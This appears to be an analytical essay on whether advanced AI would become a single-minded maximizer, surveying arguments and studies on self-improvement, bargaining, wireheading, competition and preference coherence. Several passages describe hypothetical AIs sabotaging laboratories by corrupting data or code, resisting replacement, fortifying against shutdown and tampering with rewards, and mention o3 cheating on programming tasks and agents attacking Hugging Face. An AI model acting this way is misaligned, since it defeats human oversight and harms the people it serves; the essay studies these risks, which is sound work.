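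Drexler expects such services to be able to do practically everything people want from a superintelligence, including developing new services. He doubts that an open-ended agent would make many human goals easier to achieve, apart from goals that explicitly aim to optimize the world. If he is right, people would have little need for anything like a paperclip maximizer. But he is describing a way to use great intelligence safely, and his argument doesn't show that an agent with an unlimited goal would exchange it for a limited one.

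Drexler also accepts that a collection of limited services could expand as a whole. Companies keep useful software and scrap the rest, so an economy full of AI services would tend to preserve itself, improve its technology and acquire resources, as the present economy does. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a biologist's word for movements such as a plant's growth towards light, and insists that they don't amount to a will.

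### Language models with limits

Engineers can also tell a language model what the limits are. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how well this works with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. They ran each model ten times, for 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the rules, the full history of its actions and rewards, and the current state, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

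In one of the four environments, the model harvested a resource that grew back faster when more of it remained. The resource started at its maximum of 20 units. An agent that took 5 units at every step would keep it at that level and collect 500 over the run. An agent that took all 20 immediately would get one unit at each later step, for a total of 119.

The second environment worked like a body that needs food. The model had to keep a level near a target while random changes lowered it by one unit per step on average. It earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but when the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance. A model that consumed 20 units and ended 30 above the target would gain 20 points and lose 300. The third environment had two such levels. In the fourth, the model could add up to 10 units per step, split between two stockpiles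 with diminishing returns, and it lost points if they became unequal.

In some runs the models did well throughout. In many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then either pushed a level far beyond its target, sometimes by increasing amounts, or pursued one objective and ignored the other even when the penalties outweighed the gains. With only ten runs per model, any estimate of the failure rate would be rough, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these failures systematic enough to compare them to the behavior of a runaway optimizer.

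Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models overconsumed partly because they imitated themselves, repeating their past actions instead of learning from the consequences. A model that had just consumed 2, 4 and 8 units might consume 16 next because that continues the pattern. The models weren't exploiting a badly written reward, since overconsuming lost them points, and the history still fit in their context windows.

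If so, the models had no hidden goal of maximizing anything, and a more capable model might not make the same mistake. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence's goals. It is better evidence that a system can read and explain a limit without respecting it.

### Fear of a successor

A machine with an unlimited goal could still hold back out of caution. In many catastrophe scenarios, an AI improves itself repeatedly until nobody can control it. Salib, a law professor, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved AI would threaten the original much as a superintelligence threatens people.

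Salib begins with a paperclip-making AI that builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts taking apart the hardware its creator runs on, and the creator can't stop it. The creator could try to avoid this by copying its own goal into the new AI. But if that goal is to maximize the paperclips that the AI itself makes, the new AI will try to maximize its own output rather than its creator's, and the two will compete for wire. Salib thinks such goals are likely, since training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

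A goal that counted every paperclip in the universe would remove the rivalry, but training may not have given the first AI the goal its makers wrote down. Suppose they rewarded it for making paperclips and it came to value bending metal into that shape. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider this a disaster because it values the bending.

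Something similar has happened on a small scale. Salib describes an AI that learned to collect keys and open chests in a setting where chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that doing so is dangerous, and aligning the improved version, or making sure it keeps the original's goals. He expects an AI to recognize the danger first, since ordinary people who watch films can already do so, and to learn how to align the improved version last. If so, the AI would stop at roughly human ability until it had solved alignment, and people might solve it first.

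Salib also considers an AI that could align its successors before it could improve itself. Such an AI would have nothing to fear from self-improvement, so it would improve as far as possible. But he argues that if this order were likely, alignment would have to be easier than building better AI, so people should be able to solve alignment soon as well.

Salib's argument is less convincing for improvements that need no new training. An AI could run a million exact copies of itself, or run the same program on faster chips. Salib replies that copies might compete, that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended, and that a much faster mind could develop new priorities. These risks are real but seem much smaller than the risk of training an unfamiliar mind from scratch.

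### Is the gamble worth it?

Even a serious risk might not deter a maximizer from improving itself. Suppose an AI expects to make a million paperclips if it stays as it is. If it improves itself now, there is a 10% chance that its successor will keep the goal and make a trillion, and a 90% chance that the successor will want something else and make none. Improving itself would yield 100 billion paperclips on average, so it takes the risk. People would be horrified by a 90% chance of destruction, but this AI values its own survival only as a way to make paperclips.

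A machine that wanted only a million paperclips would decline to improve itself, since it could already make them. An AI with a modest goal therefore has more reason to be cautious about self-improvement than one with an unlimited goal, though the unlimited goal is what makes self-improvement dangerous to everyone else.

Salib's AI could also solve alignment first and improve itself afterwards. If this takes ten years and nobody interferes, waiting is worth nearly the full trillion. But suppose that in any year its owners might replace it or a rival might overtake it, leaving it unable to make any paperclips. If the chance of this is 10% each year, the AI survives the ten years with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and waiting is worth about 350 billion. If the chance is 30%, it survives with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and waiting is worth about 28 billion, so it improves itself immediately.

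Competition can therefore destroy the restraint. Salib recognizes this, and suggests that AIs might cooperate better than human laboratories do, because they could show each other their code and only a few would be able to improve themselves at first. He says they might also prevent people from building anything better, for example by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware.

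This might save humanity from a superintelligence, but it is hardly the restraint the critics had in mind. An AI that sabotages laboratories to protect its position is already seeking power. It has only postponed improving itself, and would resume once it could do so safely. If it still wanted to maximize paperclips, people would then face the machine they had feared, and it would have better control over its successors.

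### Threats and bargains

Sometimes a machine could serve its goal best by giving it up. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds, but will otherwise maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips.

Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the prisoner rewrites itself and joins in protecting ecosystems. Häggström says it would give in under the two classical theories of rational choice. It apparently wouldn't under functional decision theory, a newer and disputed theory intended partly to make agents immune to blackmail. Others have little reason to threaten an agent they know will never give in. So whether a superintelligence would give in may depend on an unsettled question about rationality.

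Trade can have the same effect as threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, which Häggström also wrote, with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, opens with a story about a paperclip maximizer whose programmers can still switch it off. The maximizer considers promising to look after them, but realizes that it would break the promise once it was safe, and that they would expect this. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity and gives each of the three a third of the weight. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

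The paper explains the problem of promises with a game. An AI offers to reward Alice if she treats it well. Suppose good treatment is worth 10 to the AI, and it loses 3 by giving the reward. Once Alice has treated it well, the AI does better by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, so the AI gets nothing. But if the AI visibly changes its values so that it would lose more than 3 by breaking a promise, Alice can trust it. It then ends up with 7, which is better even by its original values.

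A machine will generally make a change like this only if it expects to do better by its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of its new goal. A machine far more powerful than anyone else has no reason to bargain, so it would not care how others treat it. A maximizer that became powerful quickly enough could therefore keep its goal, and this is the case that worries people most.

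The third condition is difficult for a different reason. In the story, people suspect the machine of pretending, so it simplifies its code to let them read its goals. But as Salib points out, a present-day system's learned goals are scattered among billions of numbers, and people can't reliably read them. A promise from such a system would look the same whether or not its goal had changed. Even the machine in the story can't quite trust itself, and it searches hard for a hidden mechanism that its earlier self might have planted to restore the old goal.

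Salib's AI holds back from improving itself because it can't tell what goals an improved version would have. If machines learned to read goals from code, they could check their successors and would have less reason to avoid improving themselves. But they could also make credible bargains, which would strengthen the other reason for restraint.

Bargaining also doesn't always lead to kindness. Omohundro suggested that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself, to discourage attacks. The story ends with thousands of superintelligences competing for the resources of the universe, each giving up a little more of its original goal to influence the others. They end up with almost the same values, which they have shaped for survival. The former paperclip maximizer has become much less single-minded, but nothing in this process ensures that it cares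 about people.

### Taking the reward directly

A machine that seeks a high score might find it easier to tamper with the score than to do the work. AI researchers call this wireheading. Some people find it reassuring, since a superintelligence might set its reward to the maximum and then do nothing more.

An agent that really wanted paperclips wouldn't do this. If it has a counter in its memory that records how many exist, changing the counter to a trillion makes no paperclips, so it doesn't serve the agent's goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström conclude that if a machine does this, people were mistaken about its final goal. It wanted a high number in the counter and made paperclips only to raise that number.

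That machine might still not stop. If its goal is to store the largest possible number, more memory would let it store a larger one. If the number has a maximum, the machine can reach it at once, but it then has to keep the number there. Somebody might cut the power, repair the counter or build a rival that needs the hardware.

Suppose the machine gets 1 point for each year the signal stays at its maximum, and each year there is a 1% chance of losing the signal for good. It can expect about 100 points. Reducing the annual risk to 0.1% raises this to about 1,000, and reducing it to 0.01% raises it to about 10,000. Each tenfold reduction adds more points than the last, so, much like the machine that keeps recounting its million paperclips, this one has no natural point to stop building walls, spare power stations and defences against people.

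A short horizon would change the result. If the machine halved the value of a point for each year of delay, cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.1% would raise its expected total only from about 1.98 to 2.00. It would gain little from building a fortress, unless it could do so quickly and with few resources. A penalty for each precaution would also help restrain it, if the penalty covered the right things.

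*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested what happens when an agent can satisfy itself directly. The agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in small grid worlds. It received a reward for finishing, and it also had three artificial needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. These needs grew over time, and the agent earned points for relieving them. In some runs it also had a button that reset all three needs to zero.

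The points from the needs had a strict limit. If D is the total pressure of the needs, each step paid the amount by which D fell:

r = D(before) − D(after).

These rewards add up to the starting pressure minus the final pressure, because the intermediate values cancel. The pressure started at 0.75 and can't be negative, so pressing the button could earn at most 0.75 in an episode. Metoyer sampled 200 layouts of each world and found that an agent could always earn more than that by solving the task. The best strategies found pressed the button once or twice and still solved the task.

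The agents didn't learn this. In one world, agents without the button learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs, and agents with it in 2 of 80. In another, agents without the button learned the task in all 20 runs, and agents with it in none of 20. In the first world, agents with the button learned the task in every run when each press carried a penalty of 0.1, but in 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01.

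The results are evidence that limiting a reward doesn't automatically prevent tampering, but they don't show that machines stop working once they are satisfied. The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they had failed to learn the task rather than chosen satisfaction over work. They also couldn't protect the button from interference. A better learner would presumably have pressed the button and then finished the task.

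### A hundred goals

Pinker pointed out that even a car serves several purposes. A superintelligence with a hundred goals might seem less likely than a paperclip maximizer to use up the planet for any one of them.

Yudkowsky disagrees. He supposes that training produces a machine with a hundred strange, unplanned goals. At least one of these would probably cover so much of the world that the machine could always achieve it slightly better by spending "one more erg of energy" (a very small amount). That would give the machine a reason to surround the Sun with collectors and take all of its light. If the other 99 goals each needed only a warehouse, the machine would build 99 warehouses and devote everything else to the hundredth goal.

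Diminishing returns don't remove the problem either. Suppose the value a machine gets from each goal is the square root of the resources it spends on that goal. A machine with one goal and 10,000 units of resources gets √10,000, or 100. A machine with a hundred goals and the same resources does best by giving each goal 100 units, for a total of 100 × √100, or 1,000. Doubling their resources raises the first total to about 141 and the second to about 1,414, a gain of 41% for both. The second machine spreads its resources across many goals, as people often do, but it has just as much reason to seek more.

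If every goal had a firm upper limit and the machine saw no value in further checking and guarding, it would eventually have enough resources. But a hundred limited goals would usually need more resources than one. Yudkowsky thinks such limits are unlikely to arise by accident, because values that apply to the whole world are simpler than values with an extra mechanism to confine them in space, time and effort. That is a guess about what training tends to produce, and the square-root calculation doesn't depend on it.

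Yudkowsky uses the argument against people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a luxury-goods magnate with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't spend it on something that doesn't interest him. A machine with a hundred goals would also lose little by sparing Earth, but if none of those goals involved Earth, it would have a hundred other uses for the light.

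Keeping people alive would take so few resources that a superintelligence might also do it out of only slight concern for them. Yudkowsky estimates that at 100 watts each, humanity could live on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He doesn't deny that a superintelligence could keep people alive if it wanted to, but he thinks nobody knows how to make it want to. Even if he is wrong about that, the machine's idea of keeping people alive might not resemble their own.

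## Do training and competition produce single-minded agents?

A superintelligent paperclip maximizer may be possible in principle, but somebody would have to build it, or train it by accident, and it would then have to compete successfully with machines that have other goals. Two arguments from 2026 suggest that this is unlikely. The first is that a mind devoted to a single goal would be overwhelmed by everything it had to consider, and the second is that its rivals would overtake it.

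### An endless list of obstacles

Heylighen's argument starts with animals. An animal that had to learn which berries are poisonous by eating them would soon die, so evolution has given animals a sense of taste that makes them spit out bitter ones. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they reject a bad move before natural selection can act on it. Pain, fear, curiosity and social norms work in the same way, and nothing adds them up into a single score. If a hungry animal hears a twig crack, fear may suddenly override its hunger and make it run. Heylighen thinks it is useful to have several separate concerns, because each keeps the others from going to extremes.

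Heylighen thinks a strict maximizer would face too many possibilities to evaluate because it lacks these separate concerns. Even a chess game with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. Outside a game, the possibilities are unlimited. Heylighen asks how a machine could list everything that might obstruct its paperclip factory, from hurricanes and termites to software bugs and nesting birds. Solving one problem can also create another, as when replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but introduces the risk of rust. He considers it "astronomically unlikely" that such a machine could gain enough power to exterminate humanity.

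Heylighen is right that no machine could check every possibility, but chess programs beat every human without doing so. AlphaZero learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself, and its only measure of success was the result of the game. Training on a single goal was enough for it to learn what was relevant. Heylighen could answer that chess has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice, while a factory owner rarely gets to practise dealing with hurricanes. But a company with a hundred values would face the same hurricanes and termites if it ran the same factory, so the difficulty isn't specific to agents with a single goal.

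Whether the difficulty grows faster than the machine's ability depends partly on how quickly the obstacles, ranked from worst to mildest, become less serious. Suppose the machine loses 1 unit to the worst obstacle and 1/k² to the *k*th worst. Even if the list never ends, the total loss is only about 1.64, and a machine that deals with the worst hundred loses only about 0.01 to the rest. If the machine instead loses 1/k to the *k*th worst, the total grows without limit as the list gets longer. The first million obstacles then cause a loss of about 14.4, and the worst hundred account for only 5.2 of that.

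Heylighen's argument works only in a world more like the second. Ours seems to be more like the first, since people have run factories for centuries without listing every threat to them. A machine trying to overpower humanity also wouldn't have to remove every obstacle, only cope with obstacles better than people do.

Heylighen's point about language models is more persuasive. He says that if someone asks a model to design a better paperclip factory, there is zero chance it will suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. This is probably close to the truth for a model trained only to continue text as people would, but it is less certain for one also trained to get results. Heylighen himself says that the harder developers push a system to maximize one measure, the more likely it is to look for loopholes, as o3 did when it cheated on its programming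 tasks.

So far, people have selected AI systems for being useful to them, which he thinks makes the systems submissive rather than domineering. But he warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, evolution would favour the copies that spread fastest, and they might come to compete with people for electricity.

### What would competition favour?

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a paperclip maximizer could exist and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. But it claims that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals are tied to intelligence itself have a Darwinian advantage. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who held that selection turns means such as self-preservation and the pursuit of resources into ends. On this view, selection would ultimately produce a drive for ever more intelligence,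 rather than human morality or a desire for paperclips.

The essay argues that a paperclip maximizer has disadvantages that an agent seeking intelligence avoids. The idea of a paperclip comes from human offices, so the machine has to keep working out which arrangements of matter count as paperclips as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips.

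Even a small handicap could decide a long race. Suppose the rival doubles its resources every year, while the paperclip maximizer's resources grow by a factor of 1.98, or 1% less. After 10 years the maximizer has about 90% as much as its rival, after 100 years about 37%, and after 1,000 years less than 0.005%. In a race that lasts only a few years, the handicap would hardly matter. The rival's goal may also be no easier to maintain, because "intelligence" is harder to define than "paperclip", and the rival has to keep deciding what counts as more of it.

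Apart from this disadvantage, competition selects agents by what they do, not why they do it. Imagine three machines that each start with one unit of resources, which doubles every year if they invest it. The first values intelligence for its own sake and invests everything. The second wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, so it also invests everything. After 20 years, each has about a million units. The third wants paperclips now, spends half of what it has on them every year, and still has one unit after 20 years. Competition eliminates the third machine but favors neither of the other two. It therefore selects against temporal myopia, but not against single-mindedness.

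The two patient machines would behave differently only once the second judged it safe to start making paperclips. If the competition never ended, the second machine might never start, and its final goal would make no difference. The essay replies that a goal also has to survive reflection and surprises, and that an agent that only uses intelligence may do worse at this than one that values it. But a patient paperclip maximizer would also have good reason to prepare for surprises.

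The essay also argues from human history that crude goals may broaden when they are joined to intelligence. Evolution gave people a taste for food, sex and status, yet they have built the Large Hadron Collider. But people started with many drives, and it is easier to see how several drives could produce something new than how one could. As the essay mentions, people also use contraception, which suggests that millions of years of selection for reproduction didn't make reproduction their final goal. If so, selecting machines for intelligence needn't make intelligence their final goal.

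One commenter doubts that competition would favour intelligence at all. Ants are very successful because they fit their surroundings, and software can copy itself more easily than ants can reproduce, and can also copy useful tricks from its competitors. Huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might therefore beat a few brilliant ones. Someone pointed out in reply that ants don't compete with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

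The essay calls early victory the strongest objection to its view, since a machine with a stupid goal has to win only once. It argues that the winner would still need to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants, so it could never stop thinking. This gives the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but not to give up its goal. The essay also says what would change its author's mind, including evidence that agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beat agents that optimize for intelligence in complex environments. Experiments comparing these two kinds of agents would be more informative than analogies with evolution.

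Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish what the critics want to show. A machine whose only final goal is to become more intelligent is as single-minded as a paperclip maximizer, and it would have just as much reason to use the planet's resources for its goal.

### Loosely goal-directed machines

In an AI Impacts essay on the case for AI risk, Katja Grace doubts that advanced systems have to maximize anything. Maximizing a utility function exactly takes more computation than any physical machine can do, so every real agent only approximates it. She calls such agents "pseudo-agents" and arranges them on a rough scale. A thermostat is at one end, and one that also opens and closes the windows is further along. A system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees is near the other end.

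Grace thinks many useful systems may resemble maximizers even less than people do. A household robot might follow a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and it would consider improving itself only if one of its rules happened to lead it to.

Customers have a reason to want something closer to a maximizer, since they could give it an objective and leave the planning to it. But if maximizers tend to cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, they will probably cause smaller problems too, and customers will notice. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Grace imagines an AI that makes plans and forecasts to keep Walmart profitable but never tries to manipulate everyone's brains, because it wasn't designed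 to behave that way.

The usual reply is that inconsistent preferences can lead an agent to make trades that leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it pays for a pear, then a banana, then an apple, and ends up with an apple again but three cents poorer. Training that rewards results should discourage such preferences, and an agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove them.

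Grace accepts that there is some pressure of this kind but doubts that it leads reliably to a sensible goal. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular, because it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas. She suspects that most repairs would go better than this. More broadly, she argues that the pressure has a finite strength, that a disaster would require a particular degree of consistency, and that nobody has measured either.

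The reply has become stronger since August 2022, when Grace described a possible future in which most demand was for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn a prompt into text or a picture. Developers now train agents for long programming jobs, and an agent that lost track of its aim halfway through would fail. But this requires consistency only within each job. Suppose there are ten kinds of job, and in each kind an agent could care either about doing good work or about getting a high score. There are only 2 ways for it to care about the same thing in all ten, and 1,022 ways for it to care about good work in some and a high score in others. Training doesn't pick among these at random, so the counts aren't probabilities. Still, the example shows that a system could work steadily at every job without having one goal that runs through all of them.

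### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They asked each model the same questions many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The fraction of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and a model answers it three times:

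| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 12, 14, 16 | 16 | 2.7 | 18.7 | 0.14 |
| 6, 10, 14 | 0 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 1 |

A model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. If its squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance falls from 4 to 3, its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.75.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula based on the probabilities of the answers. For programming, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. Some safety questions were open-ended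 and had no right answer, so for these they measured only how much the answers varied.

The clearest result was that error-incoherence or variance was higher in every setting when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because models think longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with above-median reasoning length were noticeably more incoherent than shorter ones, but about as accurate.

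The effect of model size was less uniform. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models made fewer errors, but variance caused a larger share of them. The trend in that share was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they apparently learned where to go sooner than they learned to move there consistently.

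When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging answers reduced it more. In a test with o4-mini, averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 3, averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.3 and error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.23. The researchers note that an agent often can't do this with actions in the world, because it can't undo them. But a superintelligence could make a plan many times, compare the results and act once.

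The researchers conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The measurements only partly support this. A chess player who wants to win may lose in a different way every time, so varied failures are compatible with a fixed goal. In most of the tasks, training had also rewarded roughly what the researchers were measuring. Where developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable. Many catastrophe scenarios begin with that mistake. The models tested all date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

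### Preferences that fit together

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

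They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome *x* an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average values of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The better these numbers predict choices that the researchers didn't use to calculate them, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

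The fit improved as models became larger. Circular preferences became rarer, and among the largest models fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a circle, compared with 25% if a model chose by tossing a coin. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

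The researchers also offered models $1,000 now or a different sum 1 to 60 months later. Hyperbolic discounting fitted the answers of larger models better, and exponential discounting fitted them worse. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the models give considerable weight to the distant future, because hyperbolic curves flatten out. If a reward one year away is worth 62.5% of its immediate value, the same reward five years away is worth 25% under hyperbolic discounting but less than 10% under exponential discounting.

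But hyperbolic discounters can change their minds as rewards get closer, so the models with the most coherent preferences between outcomes also seem to be less consistent over time. People discount hyperbolically too, and the models may simply have learned to answer as people do. The researchers left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

The forced-choice method doesn't let a model answer that it has no preference between two outcomes. If a model answers "A" regardless of the question, swapping the options gives each outcome half of the choices, and the method records indifference. A larger model that has only lost this habit will seem to have acquired firmer preferences, with fewer circular ones. Part of the improvement with size could therefore come from models getting better at answering forced-choice questions.

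To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that the preferences are an accident of phrasing, but it doesn't show that they guide what the models do. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet the researchers say it may deny this preference when asked directly. It is unclear whether the choices or the denial, if either, would predict how the model would behave in hospital software.

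The study also found that larger models gave lower ratings to a future reversal of their preferences when those preferences were strong. We would expect this from Bostrom's idea of goal integrity. However, disliking a described future is much weaker than resisting a change, and the researchers say they have no evidence that current models actively resist.

### Two kinds of coherence

The two studies reach different conclusions about where AI is heading, but they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues think that larger models increasingly resemble agents that maximize expected utility, while Hägele and colleagues find that more capable models are not consistently more coherent. The first study collected one-letter answers about what the model would prefer. The second compared repeated attempts at tasks, most of which had a correct result. A model could have consistent preferences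 and still act on them inconsistently.

The results partly agree. Choosing between a kayak and a fall in poverty takes little reasoning, and Hägele and colleagues found that larger models become more consistent on easy questions. The main conflict is over what happens during long tasks. To settle it, researchers could establish a model's preferences, then give it long tasks in which some mistakes would lead to outcomes it prefers, and check whether its mistakes tend to produce those outcomes. If they do, some of its apparent mistakes come from pursuing a goal.

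Neither study measured single-mindedness. A model that ranks hundreds of unrelated outcomes consistently is coherent, but if the ranking reflects its values, it cares about many things. The larger models also tended to dislike outcomes that would give them power through force. A paperclip maximizer would give equally coherent answers, but it would judge the kayak, the asteroid and the use of force only by their effect on paperclips. On this evidence, training on human text has not so far produced anything like a paperclip maximizer, though training for results may have different effects.

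An incoherent agent is not necessarily broad-minded. It might switch among several narrow aims, none of which involves concern for people, or it might care about people only some of the time. The small models that overconsumed after dozens of sensible steps did so without gaining any new values.

An error-incoherent system is not safe either. If each action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 actions is about 63%. Error-incoherence is also only the proportion of error that comes from variance, so a more erratic system can have a larger consistent bias. For example, a system with a total error of 100, of which 90% is variance, has a squared bias of 10, while one with a total error of 5, of which 20% is variance, has a squared bias of 4.

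Copies of an agent can do harm even if they don't all behave alike. Many of the OpenAI agents never joined the attack on Hugging Face, but the others still broke in.
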